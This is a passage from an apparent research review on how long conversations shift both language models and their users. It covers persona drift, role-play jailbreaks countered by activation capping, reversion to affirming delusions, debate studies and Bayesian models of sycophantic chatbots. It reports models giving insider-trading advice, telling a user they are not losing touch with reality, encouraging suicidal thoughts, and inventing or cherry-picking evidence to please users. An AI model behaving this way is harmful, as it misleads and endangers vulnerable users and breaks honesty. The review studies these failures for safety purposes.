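Movement in the opposite direction can be consistent. Someone who says that chess is a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby. But consistency can't explain the effect of changing the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. When Armstrong used the prompt to tell the last model in the table to answer as a survey respondent, the answers moved the same way in 12% of pairs. When Armstrong told it to act as a helpful assistant, the figure was 81% for the same questions.

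Armstrong also examined the models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Subtracting the activations after No from those after Yes gives a direction, a pattern of change across all these numbers. Armstrong averaged these differences over many questions to get a single direction for each model. When Armstrong held the activations constant along that direction, at most 17% of the effect remained in any model. Doing the same with a random direction left most or all of the effect.

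The intervention also made Gemma 2 27B far worse at predicting ordinary text, although leaving the first token untouched avoided most of the damage. Even then, two small Qwen3 models kept their original answers to only 60% and 66% of standalone questions. The direction seems to carry both the influence of a model's last answer and part of its general tendency to say yes or no.

A forced one-word answer is very different from a real conversation, and this design can't show whether the word has to appear in the model's own turn to have an effect. The model may not need to have written the text. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model's internal representation of what is factual can flip during a conversation, and that replaying a script written by a different model has a similar effect.

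### Finding the assistant among other characters

A long conversation may also change a model's whole manner. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this persona drift in the activations of three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. A language model first learns to continue all kinds of text, including the speech of many characters. Later training makes it favour one of them, the helpful assistant. The researchers located this character in four steps:

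1. They listed 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and prophet, and had each model answer 240 questions in every role, using five different prompts per role.
2. They discarded responses that didn't play the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get one list of numbers for each role.
3. They did the same for answers the model gave as its ordinary self.
4. They subtracted the average of the roles from the average for the ordinary self. The resulting direction is the *Assistant Axis*.

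Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two shows the calculation. Suppose the assistant's average is (5, 4) and the roles' average is (2, 0). The difference is (3, 4), which becomes (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. A reply's score is 0.6 times its first activation plus 0.8 times its second. The assistant's average scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2, and the roles' average scores 1.2. A reply with activations (3, 1) scores 2.6, which is much closer to the roles' score than to the assistant's.

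Lu and colleagues had good reason to think that the axis captures something about character. They found a similar direction when they searched for the main way the roles differed, without specifying which end was the assistant. Changing the activations along the axis also changed behaviour. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was a language model called Qwen. After the researchers shifted its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience.

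### Which conversations moved the models

The researchers then had other AI models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks, and philosophical discussions about AI. Five invented users with 20 topics each produced 100 conversations of each kind, up to 15 turns long. The researchers used the average activations of each reply to track the model's position on the axis from turn to turn.

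In coding and writing, the models drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they finished much closer to the role-playing end. All three models showed this pattern, whether Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user.

Lu and colleagues also predicted each reply's score from the meaning of the user message just before it, which explained 53% to 77% of the variation in scores. Low scores followed messages that pressed the model to reflect on itself, asked what its experience was like, requested a particular literary voice or disclosed emotional vulnerability. High scores followed requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical advice.

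The same messages explained only 10% of the *change* in score from one reply to the next. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position. Their analysis doesn't quite establish this, because it didn't include the previous position as a predictor. It also pooled all four kinds of conversation, so a message that only shows the conversation is therapy-like already predicts a low score, whatever the model's earlier replies contributed.

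One of their example conversations suggests that users can pull a model back. The user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen began far from the assistant end and gave unethical advice. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, Qwen's score climbed back into the assistant's range, and in half of the runs it refused the next harmful request, which was for help with a fake passport. The context still contained its replies as the broker, but it also contained its newer, more assistant-like ones.

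### Harm, and a limit on the activations

A model can leave the assistant character without doing any harm. To test how often harm follows, the researchers produced 2,750 opening replies by combining the 275 roles with ten harmless questions. They followed each opening with 440 harmful requests. The further the opening reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model then gave a harmful answer, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, as the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

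In that test, an instruction to play a role caused the distance, so the test doesn't show how much harm follows when a model drifts gradually. On that question, Lu and colleagues have only a few example conversations, in which a person or another model played a vulnerable user. In one, the user became convinced that Qwen was conscious. Qwen was guarded at first, but by the time the user mentioned worried relatives, it was telling the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama supported an isolated user's wish to withdraw from everyone and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

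The researchers' remedy, *activation capping*, sets a minimum score on the axis. If h is the model's activations at some layer, v the axis scaled to length 1, and τ the minimum, the new activations are

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

In the two-number example, the minimum is 5, so a reply that scores 2.6 gets 2.4 × v added to its activations, which raises its score to 5. A reply that scores 6 doesn't change. Lu and colleagues set the minimum near the assistant's average and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

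Capping reduced harmful replies to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60%. These jailbreaks try to get around a model's safety training by giving it a character to play. The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose this setting by comparing many on these same tests, so it might do slightly worse on new ones. They didn't test creative writing, which could suffer because requests for a literary voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant.

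When the researchers applied capping and replayed the example conversations with the same user messages, Qwen gave measured answers about consciousness and Llama recognised the user's distress. The models in these experiments are smaller than the leading commercial ones and didn't use extended reasoning, so current products may drift more or less.

### Drift in a long programming session

Fifteen turns may be too few for a coding conversation to show much drift, and replies about code may not be the best place to look for it. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a real, recorded Claude Code programming session with 1,242 user turns. They copied it at 12 points and asked 23 models unrelated questions, such as which programming language they liked best. They asked these questions only in the copies, so the answers couldn't affect the rest of the session.

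Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner. Seventeen of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after meaningless text of the same length. For example, a model that would normally deny having preferences might choose Python instead. In many models, the change was present at the earliest point measured and didn't build up steadily. Text from an unrelated session had about as much effect, so the change didn't depend on this session's particular history.

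Naming a favourite language is a milder change than those in the conversations with vulnerable users, but drift sometimes had practical effects too. Some Anthropic models became wordier and more often broke instructions about output format. Ding and colleagues tried adding one short exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed the expected style. This restored the usual manner in nearly every model they measured, and the effect didn't fade in the stretches they tested. Results from their placebo exchanges suggest that the interruption itself may have caused much of the recovery.

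### Corrections that last only a few turns

A reminder may be less effective if the user keeps returning to the same subject. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026), a small study posted on the forum LessWrong, tested Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen with simulated users who made delusional claims. In conversation, the models affirmed claims that they correctly criticised when shown them alone.

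Luthra tried several corrections partway through the conversations: telling the model to be honest, telling it that its engagement had made the user more confident, and having it assess its own behaviour. Each time, the models explicitly pushed back on the simulated user's claims, but they went back to affirming them within a few turns once the user returned to the original theme.

This is one author's work with few runs, and most of the corrections were tried only on Haiku. Luthra suggests that a brief correction can't outweigh all the affirming replies already in the context, but says this explanation is untested. If it is right, it supports Yao's argument that correction can't reverse drift while the old text remains. But the user also brought up the theme again each time, which alone might explain the return.

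More context doesn't always make a model more agreeable. According to Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds*, Luke Nicholls and colleagues gave five models messages from a simulated user who came to believe the world was a computer simulation. They tested each model with no earlier conversation, with some, and with a long history. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were the riskiest. 404 Media reports that the safer models grew more cautious as the chats went on.

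Models could be continuing their own earlier replies in both cases, since cautious replies stay in the context just as affirming ones do. But a long history also gives a model more evidence that the user is unwell, which could make a safer model more careful regardless of its earlier replies.

### Three explanations and how to separate them

Suppose the nurse suspects that the city hospital is plotting against her, and a chatbot has agreed with her for an hour. The model may be conditioning on its own text, so each reply that agrees with her makes another more likely. It may be mirroring her, because she mentions the plot in every message. Or its character may have changed, so it now writes like a loyal confidant on any subject.

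Any such change has to come from the context, so the nurse's messages, the model's replies or both could have caused it. But a change in the model's character should also show up when she asks about something else, which the other two explanations don't predict. Researchers could change one part of a recorded conversation at a time and see what the model writes next.

| Change to the conversation | If the model follows its own text | If it mirrors the user | If its character has changed |
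|---|---|---|---|
| Replace its past replies with neutral ones and keep the user's messages | Agrees less | Still agrees | Depends on whose text caused the change |
| Keep its past replies and remove the theme from the user's earlier messages | Still agrees | Agrees less | Depends on whose text caused the change |
| Keep all the text and ask about something unrelated | Replies normally | Replies normally | Replies in an unusual manner |
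| Keep all the text and cap activations only during the last reply | Little change | Little change | Agrees less |

The replays by Lu and colleagues resemble the last row but don't isolate the effect of character. The researchers applied capping throughout each conversation, so the model also generated new versions of all its earlier replies. The improvement at the end could have come from the cap or from the absence of affirming text in those replies.

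In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the change in the first row on ordinary tasks instead of conversations about delusions. A simulated user revealed each task over several messages. The researchers then replayed the same messages with every earlier reply replaced by "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again.

Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, where 1 is perfect, when the models no longer saw their own earlier replies. But scores rose by 0.223 on tasks where the model had to issue commands to other software, and fell by 0.133 in programming, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful drafts. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 on average, while the other four models did better.

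In a subset of 264 conversations, replacing the model's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged" raised scores by 0.069. Repeating the word until it matched the length of the original replies raised them by 0.068, so shorter context doesn't explain the improvement. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) also found that removing a model's earlier replies could restore some of its accuracy in multi-turn maths.

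Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. At least one replacement improved the result in 64% of them, though most replacements changed nothing, and a reply's distance from the end made almost no difference. Some of the improvements were probably due to chance. When the researchers twice reran 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 changed the result in the same direction in all three runs.

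These results show that a model's past replies can affect its later work even when the user's messages stay the same. They are less informative about the nurse's conversation, where the user supplies suspicions instead of task instructions. Replacing replies would also be harder to interpret there, because her messages may already contain the model's ideas. If she writes, "As you said, the parking permit proves it," deleting the model's remark about the permit leaves the claim in her message. The model might then agree again and seem to be mirroring her, although it raised the idea first. Comparing conversations where the user first raised a claim with ones where the model did would help to distinguish these cases.

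## Who moves towards whom: a debate experiment and a seven-week language study

Replaying a conversation with one side's messages held fixed separates the two parties' influence, but it stops that side from reacting. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, let people and a chatbot argue freely and measured both sides' opinions. By their main measure, the chatbot's opinions shifted and the people's barely did, but their own figures suggest that the people changed their opinions more than this measure shows.

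### Ten minutes of debate

The researchers recruited 266 US adults and gave each one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether high schools should require community service. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 9 and wrote down their reasons. GPT-4o then took the opposite side, starting from "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" even when the participant's view was mild.

One group debated a standard version of the chatbot. Another debated a personalised version, whose instructions included the participant's rating and written argument, and a short portrait of the participant based on details such as age, job and personality. Both groups had to chat for at least ten minutes and send at least five messages. The control group spent at least ten minutes on a fixed statement of the opposing view, which they could check on the web, and wrote a note about it.

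Everyone then rated the topic again. To get a matching figure for the model, the researchers gave GPT-4o the whole conversation and asked for its final rating. They reduced the nine-point scale to five points and calculated how far each side had moved, ignoring the direction.

| Group | People | Average change, people | Average change, model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 83 | 0.75 | 0 | 3.41 | 3.43 |
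| Standard chatbot | 84 | 0.87 | 1.19 | 3.46 | 1.71 |
| Personalised chatbot | 82 | 0.93 | 1.48 | 3.54 | 1.65 |

The group sizes add up to 249, but the paper reports a final sample of 259. The regressions also use these group sizes, so 259 is probably a slip that doesn't affect the results.

People who chatted didn't change significantly more than the control group. The model changed a great deal, and the gap between person and model roughly halved. In 133 of the 166 debates, the two sides ended closer together without trading places. The model moved further in 89 of these, the person moved further in 36, and they moved equally far in eight.

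### What absolute change hides

Suppose two participants start at 2 on the five-point scale and the model starts at 5. If one participant moves to 3 and the other to 1, their average absolute change is 1, but on average they are no closer to the model. If both move to 3, the average absolute change is still 1, but both are closer. In the control group, people moved by 0.75 points on average and the gap hardly changed, so their movements towards and away from the opposing view must have cancelled out.

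In the standard group, the gap fell by 1.75 points while the model moved by only 1.19. Even if the model moved only towards its participant, people must have moved towards the model by at least 0.56 points on average. The same subtraction gives at least 0.41 points in the personalised group. Debating the chatbot may therefore have moved people towards it, an effect that comparing 0.75 with 0.87 would not show.

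Jiang and colleagues don't report this calculation, and the control group's figures are a reason to be cautious about it. Its members started, on average, only 0.59 points from their own end of the scale. For their movements to cancel out, they would have had to use about two-thirds of that room to move further from the opposing view, which is a lot for people who had just read an argument for it. The researchers plan to publish their data, and the direction of each person's change would show whether the movements cancelled out.

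### Persuasion or a fading role

It is also unclear why the model changed its position. The researchers had assigned GPT-4o a position to defend, but their instructions added that "you may evolve your stance based on compelling points the user raises", which allowed it to soften after a reasonable objection.

The model started at one end of the scale, so it could only move towards the other. If it gradually dropped the role and returned to a chatbot's usual balanced answers, the researchers would record this as movement towards the participant. The average change was less than two points, so the typical model moved towards neutral but didn't adopt the participant's view. Lu and colleagues saw something similar when ordinary requests brought a role-playing model back to its usual assistant character.

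In the control group, the model's rating didn't change, but nobody had talked to it. To find out whether arguments matter, researchers could assign the model the same extreme stance and have some users spend ten minutes asking it neutral questions or agreeing with it. If the model drifted towards the middle just as far, participants' arguments would not explain the shift.

The final ratings are somewhat noisy too. Two people and GPT-4.1 judged 50 of the model's closing arguments, and GPT-4o's own rating exactly matched the majority verdict 66% of the time. Such errors could make the estimated size of the shift less precise, but they are unlikely to explain why the gap halved.

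Both people and the model changed their stance less often as the debates went on, and the decline was steeper for people. However, the data for later turns come only from the longest conversations, and someone still arguing after twenty messages may have been harder to persuade from the start.

### Personal details and personal stories

Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplified the shifts on both sides. But they compared each chatbot group only with the control group, not with the other chatbot group. A rough test using the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.10 for the difference between the two chatbots' shifts, and people's average change differed by only 0.06 points between the two groups. Six people traded sides with the personalised chatbot and one with the standard chatbot, which is suggestive, but seven cases are too few to show much.

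The personalised model could plausibly shift more, since memory profiles made several models more agreeable in Jain and colleagues' experiment. It also had the participant's written argument before the first message of each debate, so it had more to concede to from the start.

According to the paper's abstract, personal stories were the most likely trigger for a change of stance on either side. The detailed results don't support this for the model, which changed its stance after 41% of logical arguments, 40% of personal stories and 40% of emotional appeals. Another version of the paper leaves logical arguments out of the comparison, which makes stories and emotion seem more distinctive. GPT-4.1 labelled the tactics in each message, and a researcher who checked a sample of participants' messages found that 30 of the 61 labels it had applied were wrong.

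To study the chatbot's influence on people, the researchers looked only at the 73 participants who had changed their opinion by the end. Among them, a change followed 83% of the messages in which the chatbot asked about organisations or sources. In a debate about checking ages online, for instance, it asked what a participant would require of an independent organisation that ran the checks. The participant described a non-profit, non-partisan body and grew more favourable to the idea. But including only people who changed their minds makes every tactic look more effective than it was, and the researchers couldn't see how the same questions affected everyone else.

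Participants rated half of the messages that used personal stories as persuasive, a higher share than for any other tactic. But a message can feel persuasive because it agrees with the reader. One participant had described years of volunteering at school, and the chatbot built its reply around that experience. The participant called the reply persuasive and became firmer in their original view.

Jiang and colleagues also argue that people underestimated how far the chatbot had moved towards them. Participants rated how similar the two positions were at the start and end. Compared with the control group, perceived similarity rose by 29% of the scale with the standard chatbot and 36% with the personalised one, while the measured gap shrank by 44% and 48% of its scale. People evidently noticed the convergence and may have underestimated it. The ratings are hard to compare exactly with the measured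 gap, because even the control group reported more similarity at the end, although neither side had moved closer on average.

### Popular advice and an unchanged donation

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, did not assign their chatbot a side to defend. They entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how they would split the prize with the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, if they won. The researchers would carry out the winner's split. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant acting as an adviser, and some decided alone. The final sample of 572 included the human advisers.

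| | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Average words written by the adviser | 525 | 65 |
| Conversations in which the adviser affirmed the person's choice | 87% | 47% |
| Conversations in which the adviser suggested an amount | 64% | 33% |
| Average amount suggested | £36.7 | £35.9 |
| Average final donation | £25.8 | £28.3 |

People rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing, by about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Each person had only one adviser, so "prefer" in the title refers to these ratings, not to a choice between the two. The human advisers were strangers who wrote little, and a friend or a financial adviser might have done better. Only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human, but the main results were the same among those who did.

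Despite the higher ratings, there was no detectable effect on donations. People who decided alone gave £30.4 on average, and none of the differences between the three groups was statistically significant. The figures are still compatible with AI advice lowering donations by as much as £10 or raising them by about £1, compared with no advice.

The advised groups also had to state a provisional amount before the conversation, while people who decided alone did not. This amount strongly predicted the final donation, and stating it may have made people less likely to change their minds. Individual changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in the average donation. After talking to a human adviser, one person cut their donation by £97 and another raised theirs by £72.

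The model's own answers changed far more. When Maier and colleagues asked it about the decision without a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 queries, whether they asked it as a participant or as an adviser. In conversations where it named an amount, it suggested less than £37 on average, about the same as the human advisers. Maier and colleagues attribute this to the model accommodating the person's perspective.

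This is better evidence of human influence on a model than the debate experiment, because no one had assigned the model its original answer or invited it to change. But a conversation differs from a single query in other ways. For example, the model might suggest a moderate amount to anyone who seems to be deciding for themselves, whatever they say about money. Maier and colleagues don't report whether people who planned to give more also received higher suggestions. That comparison would help show whether the model was responding to each person's preference.

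### Seven weeks with a writing tutor

When two people talk, they also tend to pick up each other's words and sentence patterns, which makes it easier for them to understand each other. Massaro and Beccia's *Co-Adaptation in Human–Machine Interaction* summarises three analyses of how much this happened between ChatGPT and one graduate student learning English, who used it for seven weeks for help with academic writing.

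The student and ChatGPT were both formal and polite at first. Over the weeks, the student's messages became shorter and more casual, with less careful punctuation and no goodbyes. ChatGPT kept writing cheerful, complete paragraphs in the style of a teacher. By the end, the two wrote in very different styles but worked together smoothly.

The student usually introduced a term such as "scientific writing", and ChatGPT then used it too, sometimes more than it needed to. ChatGPT also repeatedly answered questions beginning with "Can" using sentences built around "can" or "cannot". This shared wording appeared within a session and then faded, but the two stayed on the same topics throughout, moving from small editing problems to the structure of research papers and finally to questions of authorship.

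*It Takes Two to Tango* looked at the psychological side of the same conversations. According to Massaro and Beccia, Chen and Ostolaza used software that scores text by the kinds of words it contains. ChatGPT's language was consistently more analytical and the student's more open and spontaneous, but their scores came closer around week five. That week, the student kept objecting to ChatGPT's account of the three "moves" in a scientific introduction until it matched what the course taught. In week seven, the student described an ethically doubtful case of authorship, and ChatGPT's answers took a more explicitly ethical position.

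Massaro and Beccia conclude that the student led most of the adaptation. They attribute the fading word matches to ChatGPT's lack of lasting memory, since each session started without the earlier wording. This is reasonable, but a change of topic would have a similar effect, because people stop using the word "paragraph" when they move on to giving presentations. The lack of memory also can't explain why ChatGPT kept its formal style within a session, when the student's casual messages were in its context.

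The student's adaptation didn't always bring the two closer together, and co-adaptation doesn't require that. Dropping the greetings and full sentences was probably a sensible response to a partner that understood short commands just as well. With only one student and one kind of task, the study can't show how common these patterns are.

### Trying to say the same word

Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025), in *Human Alignment*, tested adaptation with a simple game. Two players each write a word without seeing the other's. The words are then revealed, and both players try to write the same word in the next round without reusing an earlier one. In one game, a person and GPT-4o took seven rounds to meet:

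| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | sunshine | stairs | step | dark | loft | hatch | door |
| GPT-4o | cellar | rays | basement | ladder | shadow | attic | door |

In the second round, the person moved to something found near a cellar, while the model moved to something that comes from the sun. Each had responded to the other's previous choice, so their new choices still didn't match.

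The researchers asked 20 English speakers in the UK to play 16 games each, half with GPT-4o and half with another person. The label on the screen was sometimes false. After the researchers removed incomplete and irregular games, the rest averaged 6.4 rounds with a human partner and 8.4 with the model. The difference in rounds was statistically significant among games in which the players met. The success rates, 78% with a human partner and 72% with the model, were not significantly different.

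People also chose words less closely related to their partner's last word when they played with the model. The label made no detectable difference, whereas in the face experiment by Glickman and Sharot, people gave way more often when they thought the answers came from an AI. In the word game, the partner's words seem to have mattered more than the label, although 20 players may be too few to reveal a small effect.

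Cazalets and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o moved towards people's words more than a human would, so people stayed near their own and let it come to them. A rough calculation shows why this could be good teamwork. Treat the two words as points a distance d apart. If the person covers a share p of that distance and the model covers a share q, the new distance is

d′ = d · |1 − p − q|.

If a person and a model start a distance d apart and each covers half of it, they meet. If the model covers 90% and the person still covers half, they pass each other and end up 0.4d apart. The person can correct this by covering only 10%. Someone who seems less responsive may therefore have adapted very well to a partner that moves too much.

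This explanation is speculative. In a questionnaire after each game, people didn't report significantly different strategies for human and AI partners, so they may not have noticed the model giving way. GPT-4o's vocabulary also differs from most people's, and its words may have been harder to build on. The researchers told it to start with a "really random" word and used settings that made its choices more varied, which could also have slowed the game. Their statistical tests treat games by the same player as independent, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 228 independent games.

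### How memory changes who adapts

In most of these experiments, the model gave way more visibly than the person. Over many sessions, the person could still move further, because the person remembers the last session and a model without stored notes does not.

In an invented example, a person starts at 0 and a model at 10 on a scale of how formal their writing is. In every session, the person closes 10% of the initial gap and the model closes 40%. The person keeps the whole change until the next session. The model goes back to 10 each time if it has no memory, but continues from where it stopped if its memory is perfect.

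| At the end of session | Person, model without memory | Model without memory | Person, model with memory | Model with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 5.2 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 9.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The model adapts four times as much as the person in every session, whether or not it has memory. After 20 sessions, the person is close to the model's starting point if the model has no memory, but the two meet near the person's starting point if it does. A ten-minute experiment would give the same result in both cases, so it couldn't predict which outcome would follow.

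Real people don't keep every change. For example, the value shifts that followed a conversation with a thinking partner were no longer detectable one task later. People also talk to others between sessions, and they may move away from the model, as the student's style did. The numbers only illustrate how forgetting on one side can reverse the long-run result.

Forgetting between sessions has drawbacks and benefits. In a later session, the student might have to correct the same account of a scientific introduction again, and the nurse might have to repeat why she won't consider a long drive. But if the nurse had argued a model out of a sound warning about her pension the night before, a new session would give her another chance to hear it, whereas a model that remembered how the argument ended might start by agreeing with her.

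Massaro and Beccia leave open whether persistent memory would make shared language last. That probably depends on what the system stores. A note that the student prefers short replies could preserve a useful adjustment without preserving the model's agreement about anything else. A summary of the whole conversation might preserve both, including a point the model conceded only because the student kept pressing.

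## Can a rational user be misled? Two Bayesian models and a rule-discovery experiment

Two papers from February 2026 conclude that a chatbot user could weigh every reply correctly and still end up sure of something false. Both model the user with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence. In each model, though, the user makes a wrong assumption about where the replies come from.

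### Bayes' rule

Suppose the nurse wonders whether the city hospital is a bad employer, and initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it is. She assumes that 60% of staff reviews are negative at a bad employer and 40% at a good one. Then she reads one negative review.

Out of 100 such cases, the hospital would be a bad employer in 50, and she would get a bad review in 30 of those. It would be a good employer in the other 50, and she would get a bad review in 20 of those. So the hospital is a bad employer in 30 of the 50 cases with a bad review, and her belief that it is one should rise to 60%.

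The calculation is quicker with odds:

new odds = old odds × P(review | bad employer) ÷ P(review | good employer)

Each bad review multiplies her odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and each good review divides them by 1.5. A good review cancels a bad one, so only the difference between their numbers matters. If she reads 12 more bad reviews than good ones, her belief goes from 50% to 99.2%. This update is correct as long as nobody has selected the reviews with her opinion in mind.

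### A chatbot that picks its evidence to please

PPC Land, a trade publication about advertising, describes the first model in detail. Kartik Chandra, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues published it as *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. It concerns a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe, and the user starts at 50%. The probabilities in the model are the same as in the nurse's example, so her question can stand in for the vaccines. Assume that the hospital is in fact a good employer. Each round has four steps:

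1. The nurse states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. At 50%, she is equally likely to say "bad" or "good".
2. The bot draws two reviews that she can't see. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of being good.
3. The bot reports one review. On an impartial turn, it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. On a sycophantic turn, it reports whatever will most raise her confidence in the opinion she has just stated, even if this means inventing a review.
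4. The nurse updates her belief by Bayes' rule, as if the bot were always impartial.

The *sycophancy rate* is the probability that a turn is sycophantic. Suppose she says "bad" and both reviews are good, which happens 36% of the time. An impartial bot reports a good review, and her belief that the hospital is bad falls to 40%. A sycophantic bot invents a bad review, and her belief rises to 60%. In the next round, she says "bad" 60% of the time, and if the bot confirms this again, her belief rises to 69%. Her first opinion was random, but she has now treated the bot's agreement as evidence twice.

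### How often users became certain of a falsehood

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven sycophancy rates, from 0 to 100%. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became more than 99% confident of the false answer at any point. For the nurse, reaching that confidence takes 12 more bad reviews than good ones.

With an impartial bot, this happened very rarely. The probabilities imply a limit of about 0.8% of conversations, however long they last, because a surplus of 12 misleading reviews is unlikely. Catastrophic spirals were significantly more common when one turn in ten was sycophantic, and became more frequent as that rate rose. When every turn was sycophantic, the replies contained no information about the hospital, and half of the users became certain of the false answer. The users who became certain of the truth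 had no better grounds than the others, because they had happened to voice the right opinion early on.

The researchers also tested a bot that invented reviews just as often but chose them at random. It caused spirals too, though fewer than the sycophantic bot at every rate of invention above zero. Its inventions don't depend on the user's opinion, so later ones are as likely to weaken her belief as to strengthen it. If such a bot always reports the result of a fair coin toss, about 23% of users will pass 99% confidence at some point in 100 rounds.

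The percentages depend on arbitrary settings. According to PPC Land, a stricter threshold or greater initial confidence in the truth lowers the rates without changing the pattern. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Playing games with knowledge*, reused the simulation with a sycophancy rate of 90% and found spirals in 53.6% of conversations. They ran 50 rounds and counted a spiral whenever the user passed 90% confidence, which takes a surplus of only six reports.

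### Misleading someone with true statements

A common proposal is to stop chatbots from inventing things, for instance by having them retrieve sources and cite them. Chandra and colleagues modelled this with a bot that reports only real data but still chooses which item to report. In the nurse's case, it can please her only if one of its two reviews happens to agree with her. Suppose she has just said "bad":

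| Reviews the bot draws | How often | Impartial bot reports a bad review | Truthful flatterer reports one | Inventing flatterer reports one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two good | 36% | Never | Never | Always |
| One of each | 48% | Half the time | Always | Always |
| Two bad | 16% | Always | Always | Always |
| Overall | | 40% | 64% | 100% |

Every review the truthful flatterer reports is real, but most of them now support the wrong conclusion. The nurse treats each one as a random pick from the hospital's reviews, but the bot chose it to agree with her.

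At the start, this selection does no harm on average. She says "good" as often as "bad", and the two kinds of selection cancel out. The harm begins when chance has moved her towards "bad" and she says it more often. At some level of confidence, the next report becomes more likely to support the false belief than to contradict it, so her belief tends to grow from then on. This tipping point follows from the probabilities above:

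| Sycophancy rate | Tipping point, inventing bot | Tipping point, truthful bot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 90% | None |
| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 54% | 80% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% |

Where there is no tipping point, the reports lean towards the truth at every level of confidence, but less strongly than an impartial bot's would. Unlucky runs are therefore more common and take longer to correct. This is why Chandra and colleagues could find more spirals at a rate of only 10% even with the truthful bot. Truthfulness still reduced the number of spirals substantially. In the simulation, the user has to get much further into a false belief by chance before the truthful bot helps keep her there.

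### A user who expects flattery

The other remedy is to tell users that chatbots may flatter them. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the informed user knows how the bot works but not its sycophancy rate. She starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and revises this estimate along with her belief about the hospital.

An informed user gives less weight to agreement. Suppose she knows that half of an inventing bot's turns are sycophantic. After she says "bad", the bot reports a bad review 80% of the time if the hospital is bad and 70% if it is good. The report therefore multiplies her odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.7, or 1.14, instead of 1.5. If the bot reports a good review instead, she can give it full weight, because the bot never invents a review that contradicts her.

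This helped a great deal. According to PPC Land, the chart showing informed users' rates has a scale that ends at 1.5%, while the chart for naive users goes up to 60%. Informed users' risk was highest at moderate sycophancy rates. It was significantly above the impartial baseline at sycophancy rates between 10% and 50%, but fell at rates of 60% and above because constant agreement is easy to notice. Users who noticed it stopped listening and remained about 50% confident, so they avoided the false belief but didn't learn the truth either.

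The informed user's remaining risk is small on average. If a person's assumptions about a source are correct, then out of every 100 times she reaches 99% confidence, she is wrong at most about once. For someone who starts at 50%, this limits the chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false answer to about 1 in 99. The informed user's assumptions are correct on average over all the sycophancy rates she considers, so her average risk across those rates can't exceed about 1%, though it can be higher at some rates. Some of this risk comes with learning from any imperfect source, including an honest one.

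Running 10,000 simulated conversations per setting makes very small increases detectable. Chandra and colleagues argue that small increases matter, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is fair as a general warning, but multiplying the simulation's rates by the number of ChatGPT users would not give a valid estimate of how many people are affected, because the rates come from arbitrary settings.

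Unexpectedly, when the two remedies were combined, informed users spiralled more often with the truthful flatterer than with the one that invented facts. The risk stayed significantly above the baseline at sycophancy rates of 20% or more. Chandra and colleagues suspect that users find flattery harder to detect when it consists of selected real facts.

The probabilities suggest another reason an informed user can be misled. If the bot is always sycophantic and invents freely, its agreement is no evidence about the hospital, and she can ignore it. If it is always sycophantic but truthful, a bad review after she says "bad" still multiplies her odds that the hospital is bad by 0.84 ÷ 0.64, or 1.31, because the bot is more likely to have a bad review to show if the hospital really is bad. She is therefore right to keep listening, but an unlucky run of reviews can still mislead her.

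### Evidence made from the user's own guess

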